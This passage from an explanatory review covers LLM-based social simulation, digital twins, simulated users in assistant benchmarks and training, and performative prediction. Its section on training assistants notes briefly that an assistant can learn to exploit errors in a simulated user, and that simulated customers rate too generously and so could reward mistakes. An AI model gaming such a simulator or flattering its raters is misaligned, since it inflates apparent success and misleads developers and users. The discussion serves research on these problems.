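$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } |h_i - t_i|}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

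A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answers 5 scores 0.833. The second measure is the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, calculated across people for each outcome.

| Source of the answers | Average accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
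| Model with the full set of earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is only a modest improvement on the 0.629 that random numbers score, and a model given no information about the person achieves nearly nine-tenths of that improvement. Giving the model more than 500 of the person's answers, rather than demographic facts alone, adds 0.002, which isn't statistically significant. The correlation did improve with more information, so the twins captured something about individuals, but a correlation of 0.197 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation between people.

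Park and co-authors reported a much higher correlation, partly because they calculated a different one, comparing answers across questions for each person. Suppose most people strongly agree that hospitals should be clean, feel lukewarm about opera and strongly oppose higher parking charges. A model that gives everybody these three answers will have a high correlation across questions for almost every person, although its answers don't distinguish any two people. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore calculates the two correlations separately.

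Average error can mislead in the same way. If personality scores on a scale from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of 0.6, a model that gives everyone the average score is off by only about half a point on average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) asked models to fill in personality questionnaires on behalf of particular people and found that many models stayed close to what would be expected of people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only in some cases. A fair test has to include people with unusually high or low scores, because a model that always predicts the average does worst on them.

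### The spread of answers in a group

In the 19 studies, the twins' individual errors didn't cancel out in the averages, which may be all that a company surveying its customers cares about. The twins' average answer differed from the people's by a mean of 0.352 standard deviations, and the difference was statistically significant for 105 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues calculate that the twins' average is about as accurate as the average from ten randomly chosen people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because the error comes from the model, not the sample size.

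The twins' answers were also less varied than the people's. Wu and colleagues use the term "average persona" for a language model's tendency to give the typical answer too often. In a game where players choose a number, GPT-4 favoured the same numbers as people did (33, 50 and 66) but chose the numbers in between much less often. Giving each agent a different persona doesn't guarantee different behaviour, so a modeller has to measure how much the agents' behaviour varies.

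A lack of variety among simulated people can change what the group does even if the average is right. Wu and colleagues cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, in which each person acts once enough others have. For example, 100 employees might be deciding whether to walk out. One will go regardless, a second will go once one colleague has gone, a third once two have gone, and so on up to the last, who waits for the other 99. All 100 walk out. The average employee waits for about 50 others, but if a simulation gives everyone that threshold, nobody walks out.

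Even an almost perfect copy can fail here. Suppose the simulation gets 99 of the employees right, but the remaining one waits for two colleagues to walk out when the real employee would have followed one. The simulated walk-out then stops after one person, even though the simulation would score almost perfectly on any test of individual answers or their spread.

Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 recent studies that simulated societies with language models. Most compared their results with real data, but fewer than half checked how varied the simulated behaviour was, and most of those that checked found less variety than among real people. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report variety alongside averages, and limit their claims to broad group-level patterns when variety is too low.

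That limit makes sense for patterns that don't depend much on differences between people. Schelling's segregation is one, because it appears even when every household has the same preference. The group-level pattern in the walk-out, however, disappears when that variety is missing. Before relying on a group-level pattern, a researcher therefore needs some reason to think that it doesn't depend much on variety. For example, they could change how much people differ in a simple model and see whether the pattern changes.

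### When simulated people interact

Many studies of interacting agents rely mainly on believability, which is a weak test because language models are so good at seeming human. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent experiment in which judges talked to a person and a model and had to say which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of cases, but this does not show that the model would act more like a person than people do.

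Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, compared simulated messages with real ones. They collected politicians' posts on X and ordinary users' replies, in English and German, and asked a small language model to write what a particular user would have written. One version received examples of the user's earlier messages in its prompt. The other was also fine-tuned, or trained further, on users' real messages. They scored the results partly by how many words and phrases matched the real message.

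Fine-tuning raised the overlap score, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.019 to 0.239 for English replies but only from 0.005 to 0.021 for German ones. A separate model predicted whether a user would reply to a post, and it was right in 98 per cent of English cases and about 70 per cent of German ones, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The English figure may overstate the model's accuracy, because the posts counted as ignored included any the user had never seen, and such posts may be easy to recognize. Münker and colleagues conclude that a simulation needs to be checked in the setting where it will be used, because success in English didn't carry over to German.

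The benchmark tests one message at a time. Every simulated reply answers a real post, and no simulated message becomes the input for the next, much like testing a learned cloud scheme on stored data. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure the errors that can build up when agents talk to one another for days.

Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence World*, let agents interact for 15 days. They built five copies of a small town, each with ten agents, the same roles, the same starting resources and the same rules against theft, violence and arson. Agents could make proposals and vote on them, and they died if they ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove them. Only the language model behind the agents differed:

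| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes, 98% in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose steadily throughout | Moderate, with real disagreement |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead within four days | Rose rapidly | A few proposals |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Few | None |
| A mixture of the four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | The most votes, with close results |

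Akkil and colleagues, who work for the company that built the platform, show one representative run per town and say that repeated runs gave the same broad outcomes. Their agents were meant to be AI agents, not copies of people, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the models imitates humans badly. But the results are a problem for anyone who wants to use such a town to model a human one. Presumably at most one or two of the towns came close to how ten real people would have behaved, and nothing in the roles, rules or starting conditions indicates which.

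The models also behaved differently in mixed groups than among copies of themselves. Testing an agent alone or in a town of identical agents therefore can't establish how it will behave in a different population.

### Auditing a simulated society

A modeller makes many choices besides which model to use, and some look too trivial to mention in a paper. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) changed such choices one at a time to see which ones altered the results.

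Ye and colleagues first simulated a prisoner's dilemma over ten rounds. If both players cooperate, each earns 3 points, and if both defect, each earns 1. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Every agent's persona described a strategic player who wants to maximize its own points. They wrote this description as a paragraph, a bullet list and a table, and ran each version 30 times with GPT-5.2.

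When two agents with the same kind of persona played each other, those with the bullet list cooperated 76 percentage points less often than those with the paragraph. Against an opponent that always cooperated, agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than those with the paragraph. This is the largest difference possible against such an opponent, so the agents with the table must have defected almost every time and those with the paragraph almost never. A researcher could have reported that strategic agents learn to cooperate, or the opposite, depending on whether they used the paragraph or the table.

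The gap between paragraph and bullet list varied by model, at about 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. Describing the game in moral terms made agents cooperate more, but changing how the program presented earlier rounds had little effect, and nobody could have known in advance which of these choices would matter.

In the second simulation, 100 agents with fixed opinions on AI regulation posted and replied on a social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues measured the share of interactions between agents on the same side. It was 46 per cent with the least segregated starting network and 54 per cent with two slightly more segregated ones. Showing agents ten recommended posts instead of five raised the share from 54 to 57 per cent. How often agents were active and how much they remembered made no significant difference.

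These two sets of results should be interpreted differently. Who is connected to whom is part of what an echo chamber is, so if echo chambers appear only in segregated networks, we learn something about when they form. Whether a persona is written as a list or a paragraph has no counterpart in the real world, so a result that depends on it reflects the program rather than society.

Ye and colleagues built their proposed audit around this distinction. The audit lists eight kinds of design change, such as changes to the model, memory, network and population size, and five kinds of presentation change, such as changes to format, wording and instruction order. Before running the simulation, researchers state their claim, choose which changes to test and decide what results would support the claim. Afterwards they report the claim as robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on the implementation,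 or inconclusive. Suggesting a hypothesis requires only a few checks, claiming to have found a cause requires more, and advising on policy requires the most.

An obvious objection is that there are too many combinations to test. Three options for each of the 13 kinds of change make about 1.6 million. Changing one thing at a time needs only 27 settings, or 810 runs at 30 runs per setting, but it misses cases where two changes matter only together. Ye and colleagues suggest starting with the choices most closely connected to the claim and listing those left untested.

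An audit can disqualify a simulation's result, but a result that passes may still be wrong, so it needs to be compared with what real people do. DeepSeek's agents, for example, cooperated equally often whichever format was used to describe them, but real people might behave quite differently.

Some researchers are more optimistic than the critics. In a position paper that Ye and colleagues cite, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend social simulation with language models as "a promising research method". Ye and colleagues partly agree, because they think these agents behave more expressively and respond more to context than hand-written rules allow. They also point out that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Survey results, for example, depend on sampling and wording, and social scientists routinely check for this. In their view, simulated societies need comparable checks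 before researchers can treat them as evidence.

Taillandier and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and set firmer limits on when simulated people can be used. They see value in using them for games and training exercises, which need only plausible characters. They accept simulations for exploring hypotheses if the pattern persists with new random seeds, reworded prompts and a different model. For explanations, they want the language model confined to a small part of a conventional agent-based model, and evidence that it explains more than a simple rule would. They consider precise forecasts, including election forecasts, unsupported by current methods. The large errors in the simulated Scottish election are consistent with this view.

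### Simulated users as test subjects

AI developers use simulated people on a larger scale, but for a narrower purpose. They test whether an assistant can handle a conversation by having it talk to a language model that plays the user. In τ-bench, a widely used test of this kind, the assistant serves customers of an airline or a shop. The model playing the customer receives instructions such as "book a one-way flight from New York to Seattle". The assistant looks up and changes information in a database, and it passes if the database ends up as it should.

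Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 real people, who did the same 165 tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2. Three separate groups went through all the tasks so the researchers could see how much people differ from one another. The researchers then ran 31 language models as customers and compared the results.

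Their User-Sim Index combines six scores from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}}{6}.$$

The first four concern behaviour: style, how much information the customer gives at once, how the customer seeks or expresses clarity, and how the customer reacts when things go wrong. Each is an average over several features. If a feature occurs at rate $M$ in the simulator and $H$ in people, its score is

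$$100 \times \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}.$$

For example, 15.3 per cent of people's messages were polite, compared with 49.0 per cent of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of about 48. To calculate ECE, which measures outcomes, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty, find the difference between the assistant's success rates with simulated and real customers at each level, and average these differences. Eval measures how closely the simulator's ratings of the assistant match people's.

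The best simulator, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 76.0. The groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. DeepSeek's total hides large differences, since it scored 88 on outcomes but only 45 on style. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing users, except within the GPT family. The features below show some typical differences:

| Feature | People | Simulated customer |
|---|---|---|
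| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that try another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

A simulated customer may open a return request with her full name, email address, order number and date of purchase, whereas a real one writes that she needs help with a return, and the assistant has to find out the rest. When the assistant makes a mistake, simulated customers politely suggest something else rather than complaining the way real people do.

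This makes the assistant's job easier. It succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people, but did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in up to 77.8 per cent. A developer who relied on the most favourable simulator would expect about 22 failures in every 100 tasks with real people, when the actual number would be about 36.

Simulated customers also rated the assistant too generously. GPT-5.1 scored it much higher than people did for sounding human and for whether they would use it again, though slightly lower for completing the task. People also disagreed with τ-bench's results, judging the task a success in 70.6 per cent of the conversations that the benchmark counted as failures. They may have been wrong in some of these cases, because they can't see the database, but the benchmark's scoring also doesn't distinguish a botched booking from one that the assistant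 rightly refused.

The index compares averages over all conversations. A simulator in which every customer is polite 15 per cent of the time scores as well on politeness as one in which 15 per cent of customers are always polite and the rest never are. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee a realistic variety of customers. The participants were playing a role, and most were English-speaking Americans, so their patience may differ from that of somebody who has really missed a flight.

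Developers might accept inflated success rates if the simulator still ranked assistants correctly. Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether it does, since their main experiment used only one assistant. They recommend comparing assistants broadly in simulation, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people, and checking whether the ranking stays the same.

It is hard to make a language model behave like a customer just by asking it to. When Zhou and colleagues added the differences they had found to a simulator's prompt, some features moved closer to people's, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2026) gives a likely reason. Developers train language models to write complete, well-organized answers, while real users phrase requests in their own ways and often put little effort into them. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* instead builds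 difficult behaviour into the simulator. The simulated users ask for services that don't exist, wander off the subject, become impatient or leave messages unfinished. They can expose weaknesses in an assistant, but a success rate measured with them is realistic only if they misbehave as often as real users do.

### Training an assistant on simulated users

Developers also train assistants on simulated conversations. The simulated user's reply determines the next state of the conversation, much as simulated physics determines what happens after a robot acts. An assistant can learn to exploit errors in the simulated user, just as a robot can learn to exploit errors in the physics.

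Suh, Raj and colleagues measured how much the choice of simulator matters in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026). They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, varying only the simulated user. In each conversation, the user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, and after at most five exchanges two other language models scored how well the assistant had done. Some simulated users were ordinary language models told to play a person. Another was fine-tuned on the human side of WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

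An assistant trained with a role-playing simulated user got better at talking to that simulator during training, but participants in a study with 283 people preferred it to the original assistant in only 50.6 per cent of comparisons, which is no measurable improvement. They preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulated user to the original in 58.1 per cent of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3.8 points.

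On WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, Suh and colleagues could compare more versions:

| Simulated user in training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas such as "impatient" | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, larger model | 75.0% |

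Larger role-playing models brought no clear gain. The fine-tuned simulator had its biggest advantage in creative writing and editing, where the assistant has to find out what the user wants. It made no significant difference in mathematics and programming. WildBench probably exaggerates the advantage, because its tasks come from the same source as the messages the simulator was trained on. The study with people doesn't have this problem and found a smaller but real gain.

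Fine-tuned simulated users did badly in the study by Zhou and colleagues, where UserLM-8B, trained by a similar method, had an index of only 62.0. The task probably explains the difference. A simulated airline customer has to follow detailed instructions, and models trained to write like users seem to lose some of this ability. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. In an open conversation, the user only has to pursue a general goal, and writing naturally matters more.

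Yu, Tomlin and colleagues trace the failure of role-playing users to what they call *simulator collapse*. A language model tends to give its most typical reply nearly every time, so an assistant trained with it learns a narrow strategy that works only for that reply. Suppose 60 per cent of real customers have their order number ready. Asking for the number works only for them. Searching by name takes more steps but works for 90 per cent of customers, whether or not they have the number. If the simulated customer always has the number, asking for it works every time, while searching by name still works 90 per cent of the time. Training therefore favours asking for the number, even though it works much less often with real customers.

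One of their two remedies, Verbalized Sampling, has the language model describe a distribution of possible replies, and the program draws from it instead of taking the most typical one. The probabilities don't have to be accurate in the example, because the better strategy wins as soon as the simulated customer lacks the number more than 10 per cent of the time. But the variety only helps if it includes what real users do, as with domain randomisation for robots. Their other remedy applies during training.

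Developers also have to decide who scores the conversations. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) has the simulated user assess each of the assistant's replies from its own point of view, and compares training on these assessments with training on a separate judge's verdicts. Feedback on every reply can show where a conversation went wrong. But the simulated customers in τ-bench were too generous, and an assistant trained to please such users could learn to repeat mistakes that real people would resent.

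Testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulated users can warn of problems before anyone recruits real people. Suh and colleagues tested each assistant with simulated users it hadn't trained with. Assistants trained with role-playing users did much worse with the fine-tuned user, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user also worked with role-playing ones. This matched the result with real people.

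Real conversations are an imperfect basis for a simulated user because they record how people wrote to the assistants of the time. The WildChat messages behind the fine-tuned user were written to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024. People's replies depended on what those assistants said, much as how quickly the hospital corridor cleared depended on whether the robot had a chime. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) examines this problem by fitting a simulated user to conversations with nine footwear shopping assistants and then testing it with four others. A simulator that ignores which assistant it is talking to makes larger errors with some assistants than with others, and the errors compound from turn to turn. It can therefore make one assistant look better than another merely because it imitates the first one's users more accurately.

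## What happens when people respond to the model?

A traffic forecast, unlike a rain forecast, can change what it predicts, because drivers respond to it. If an app predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and fill it up, so a forecast that would have been right if nobody had seen it turns out wrong. A forecast can also make itself come true. If a video site predicts that people will like a video, it shows the video prominently, and more people watch it.

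The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this problem in 1928. According to *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), he held that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the activity it predicted, and so invalidate itself.

### The Lucas critique

Governments face a similar problem when they use a model to compare policies. By the 1970s, some economists were using statistical models of the whole economy to argue that higher inflation could lastingly reduce unemployment. The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that such comparisons are invalid however well the models fit the past. The equations in these models describe people's behavior, which depends partly on what they expect. A new policy changes their expectations, and therefore the equations. Each person behaves differently under the new policy,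 whereas in the corridor with the chime only the mix of people changed.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs 100, the credit is worth 10, interest is 14 per cent a year, and wear removes 15 per cent of the machine in a year. Leaving aside other taxes, a year's use costs the firm what it pays, with interest, minus the value of what remains:

| What firms expect | Price paid, with interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
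|---|---|---|---|
| No credit now or later | 114 | 85 | 29 |
| A permanent credit | 102.6 | 76.5 | 26.1 |
| A credit this year only | 102.6 | 85 | 17.6 |

Firms have a much stronger reason to buy now if they expect the credit to end, because it then saves them 11.4 rather than 2.9. A permanent credit saves less because it also lowers the value of used machines.

Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who produced the leading estimates of the time, treated every tax change as permanent. Lucas considered a tax credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. If firms know this pattern, introducing the credit raises their desired stock of machines about 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicts. He assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and expected the ratio to be somewhat smaller with more realistic delays.

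Lucas didn't deny that the models made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept re-estimating the equations and correcting for recent errors, so they could follow gradual changes in behaviour. But this success gave no evidence about the effects of an untried policy.

Lucas proposed modelling people's preferences and constraints, such as technology, and deriving their behaviour from these. The modeller describes the policy as a rule that people know, then works out what they would do if they expected the government to follow it. In the example, the firm's aim of making a profit and the rate of wear stay the same, while its purchases change with the rule. The method can't predict how people would respond to a series of unannounced decisions, so Lucas concluded that a government has to tell citizens its plans if it wants to forecast their response.

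Preferences and technology may change too. Lucas expected those in his model of inflation to be "reasonably stable", but conceded in a footnote that technology changes. A policy can even cause such changes. If a subsidy persuades commuters to try cycling, some may come to enjoy it and carry on after the subsidy ends. A model with fixed preferences would predict that they all go back to driving.

The policy rule is also a problem. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* reports that Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon had shown that Lucas's critique applies to his own remedy. A government that changes its rule once can change it again, and people may take that into account. Grossman proposes modelling the policymakers' choices too.

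### Stable predictions and best predictions

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. The paper calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model in use. If $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of the data after people have responded to that model, and $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's error on a case $z$. A *performatively optimal* model has the smallest average error on the data it brings about:

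$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

A *performatively stable* model only has to be the best one for the data that it has already brought about:

$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

Refitting a stable model to new data returns the same model. But those data don't show how people would have responded to a different model, so a better one may exist.

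Suppose the video site predicts that a visitor will watch a video with probability $p$, and shows the video more prominently when $p$ is higher, so that the true probability is $0.2 + 0.6p$. The error is the squared difference between $p$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the visitor watches and 0 otherwise.

| Prediction | Share who watch | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
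| 1 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

The prediction of 0.5 is stable because exactly half of the visitors then watch, but it has the largest error of any prediction from 0 to 1. Predicting 0 or 1 has a lower error, even though it is wrong about one visitor in five, because it makes the visitors' behaviour more uniform. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a similar case, in which methods for finding stable models return the one with the highest error.

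Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish *learning*, which improves the model's fit to the present data, from *steering*, which changes the data to make them easier to predict. Either can lower a platform's error rate, so a falling rate isn't enough to tell which one the platform is doing.

### When refitting settles down

Developers usually deal with changing data by refitting the model again and again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this leads to a single stable model if

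$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the error function, and $\beta$ limits how fast that function's slope changes as the parameters or the data change. Each refit multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If the model predicts a single number and the error is squared, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so refitting settles whenever the outcome moves by less than the prediction does.

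Suppose an app predicts the share of drivers who will take a certain road on Monday morning. Drivers avoid the road if they expect it to be busy, so when the app publishes $p$, the share that actually drives there is

$$0.8 - 0.5\,p.$$

Each week, the app publishes the share of drivers it observed the week before as its new prediction. If it starts with 0.8, only 0.4 of the drivers turn up. It then predicts 0.4 and gets 0.6, predicts 0.6 and gets 0.5, and predicts 0.5 and gets 0.55. Every refit halves the distance to the stable prediction, 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533.

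Now suppose drivers respond more strongly, with 1.2 in place of 0.5. After a prediction of 0.8, the formula gives a negative share, so nobody takes the road. The app then predicts 0, and 0.8 of the drivers turn up, so its predictions alternate between 0 and 0.8 forever. Starting closer to the stable prediction still leads to the same cycle. From 0.4, the predictions go to 0.32, 0.416, 0.301 and 0.439, and the swings keep growing until they reach 0 and 0.8.

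A stable prediction exists here, at 0.8/2.2, or about 0.364, but refitting doesn't find it. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern by showing that some public forecast will come true as long as the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. The app could find the stable prediction by averaging each new observation with its last prediction, which moves the prediction from 0.8 to 0.4, then 0.36, then 0.364. This works because a higher prediction leads drivers to act in ways that lower the outcome. If raising the prediction instead raised the outcome by a larger amount, averaging would only slow the drift away from the stable point.

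Without continuity, there may be no such forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that would apply to the road if everybody avoided it when the prediction was 0.5 or more and took it when the prediction was lower. Every prediction from 0 to 1, inclusive, would then be wrong.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), the forecaster can choose predictions partly at random, and the predictions only have to agree with outcomes on a chosen set of statistical tests. An app that published a 0.49 chance of a full road half the time and 0.51 the rest would be right on average, since the road would be full on half of the days, but it wouldn't help a driver on any particular morning.

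### An accurate forecast of a bad outcome

When the road prediction settles at 0.533, it is exactly right, but the traffic may still be worse than necessary. Suppose the road takes 10 minutes plus 30 times the share of drivers who use it, while the alternative always takes 25 minutes. At the stable prediction, the average trip takes about 25.5 minutes. If only a quarter of the drivers took the road, the average would be 23.1 minutes. The app's data keep confirming its prediction, so they provide no reason to change it. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) uses a traffic example to describe this kind of "self-validating lock-in".

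Conversely, a forecast can be useful even though it turns out to be wrong. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them. If the help works, some of those students graduate, and the predictions about them turn out to be wrong.

Epidemic forecasts raise the same issue. In 2020, researchers at Imperial College London projected that millions of people would die of COVID-19 without social distancing. Record and Pershing (2020) point out in *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* that Britain and the United States took significant national action only after these projections, and that the epidemic then departed from the worst case. The timing doesn't prove that the projections caused the action, because signs of the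 epidemic itself were also widespread by then.

Such forecasts are hard to judge afterwards. If a model predicts that hospitals will need 10,000 critical-care beds and they need only 4,000, the model may have been poor or people may have heeded the warning. *Performative paternalism* points out that the public may follow distancing rules more closely as conditions worsen, in ways the modellers didn't anticipate.

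Record and Pershing put a forecast inside an epidemic model to test its effect. Their simulated people reduce their contacts by up to 80 per cent, with larger reductions when the forecast peak is higher. The program keeps recalculating the forecast from the current rate of contact. When people responded quickly to the forecast, the peak of infections was about 12 per cent lower than with no response, compared with about 8 per cent when they responded to current infections. A forecast that was too high lowered the peak further, and one that was too low raised it.

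These percentages depend on an assumed response and an extremely infectious disease, so they aren't estimates for COVID-19. The model also has no variable for trust, so the result about exaggeration doesn't account for people who may stop listening once they notice that forecasts are always too alarming.

### Measuring the response

If a search engine gives the top slot to the advertisement predicted to get the most clicks, the position itself brings extra clicks. *Performative Power* (2022) cites a 2015 analysis by Narayanan and Kalyanam, which found that moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 4.8 clicks per thousand views, an increase of about 21 per cent over the second slot's average of 23.3.

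Google Research tested how navigation advice affects real traffic by rerouting drivers away from selected congested stretches of road. It reports that travel times and emissions fell across the network, and that drivers benefited whether or not they were using navigation. A simulator that included only drivers using navigation would have missed part of the effect.

*Performative Learning Theory* (2026) proposes measuring how often drivers respond to such apps. If $m$ out of $n$ drivers in a sample changed their route because of the predictions, the response rate is $m/n$. The company can use this rate to calculate an upper limit on its model's error among all drivers.

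The most direct way to test whether predictions affect outcomes is to vary the prediction and see whether the outcome changes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, formalize this test and calculate how many trials it needs. They find that in some settings, too few trials are available to tell whether there is an effect.

In the road example, a weaker response takes many more days to detect. Suppose the app publishes 0.5 on some days and 0.6 on others, chosen at random, and the share of drivers also varies by about 5 percentage points from day to day for other reasons. With a response of 0.5, the two kinds of day differ by 5 points on average, and about 16 days of each are enough to detect the difference four times out of five. With a response of 0.1, the difference is 1 point, and detecting it as reliably takes about 390 days of each. In medicine, giving patients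 deliberately altered predictions may also be unethical.

### Putting the forecast inside the simulator

A simulator that represents its own use has to treat its published forecast as part of the state. For the road, one simulated day would go as follows:

1. The app publishes a prediction, and some of the drivers see it.
2. Drivers choose their routes, using the prediction if they saw it and trust it.
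3. Their choices determine the traffic on every road.
4. The app records the traffic and refits its model, while the drivers remember how accurate the prediction was.

The third step needs a traffic model that responds to route choices. *Generalising Travel Time Prediction To Varying Route Choices In Urban Networks* (2026) presents a neural network that takes these choices as input, whereas earlier predictors relied on observed traffic. It estimates total travel time with much less computation than a simulation of individual vehicles, so a developer can test many ways drivers might respond.

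The second step is harder because the simulated people must react to forecasts as real people do, and matching real people's survey answers doesn't show that they will. People may also respond more to what they see than to the facts. *Skip the Trip*, a study of air travel during the 2009 influenza pandemic, found that some people missed flights they had already paid for as public concern grew. They may have been responding to media attention, and didn't seem to respond to the number of reported cases. An epidemic simulator in which people react to the true number of infections would get the timing of such changes wrong.

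People may also change their behaviour when the official policy stays the same. *Modeling the impact of public response on the COVID-19 pandemic in Ontario* describes a period in 2020 when the public's caution rose and fell although the rules did not change. It considers whether people's resolve weakened and recovered by itself or whether they were reacting to infection numbers. Publishing different numbers would change their behaviour only if they were reacting to the numbers.

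Kehrenberg and colleagues note that developers who know the response well enough to simulate it can train a model against the simulated response without repeatedly releasing the model to the public. In the road example, two observations are enough. A prediction of 0.8 drew 0.4 of the drivers, and a prediction of 0.4 drew 0.6. A straight line through these points immediately gives a stable prediction of 0.533. This works only because the app published different predictions, just as recordings of a robot have to include different actions.

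People's responses can also change with experience. The basic theory of performative prediction assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first, so the same model always produces the same data. But drivers who have seen several bad predictions may pay less attention to the next one. If their response falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a prediction of 0.533 brings out 0.64 of them, and the stable prediction moves to 0.615. A simulator with a fixed response would miss this change, even if that response was correct at the start.
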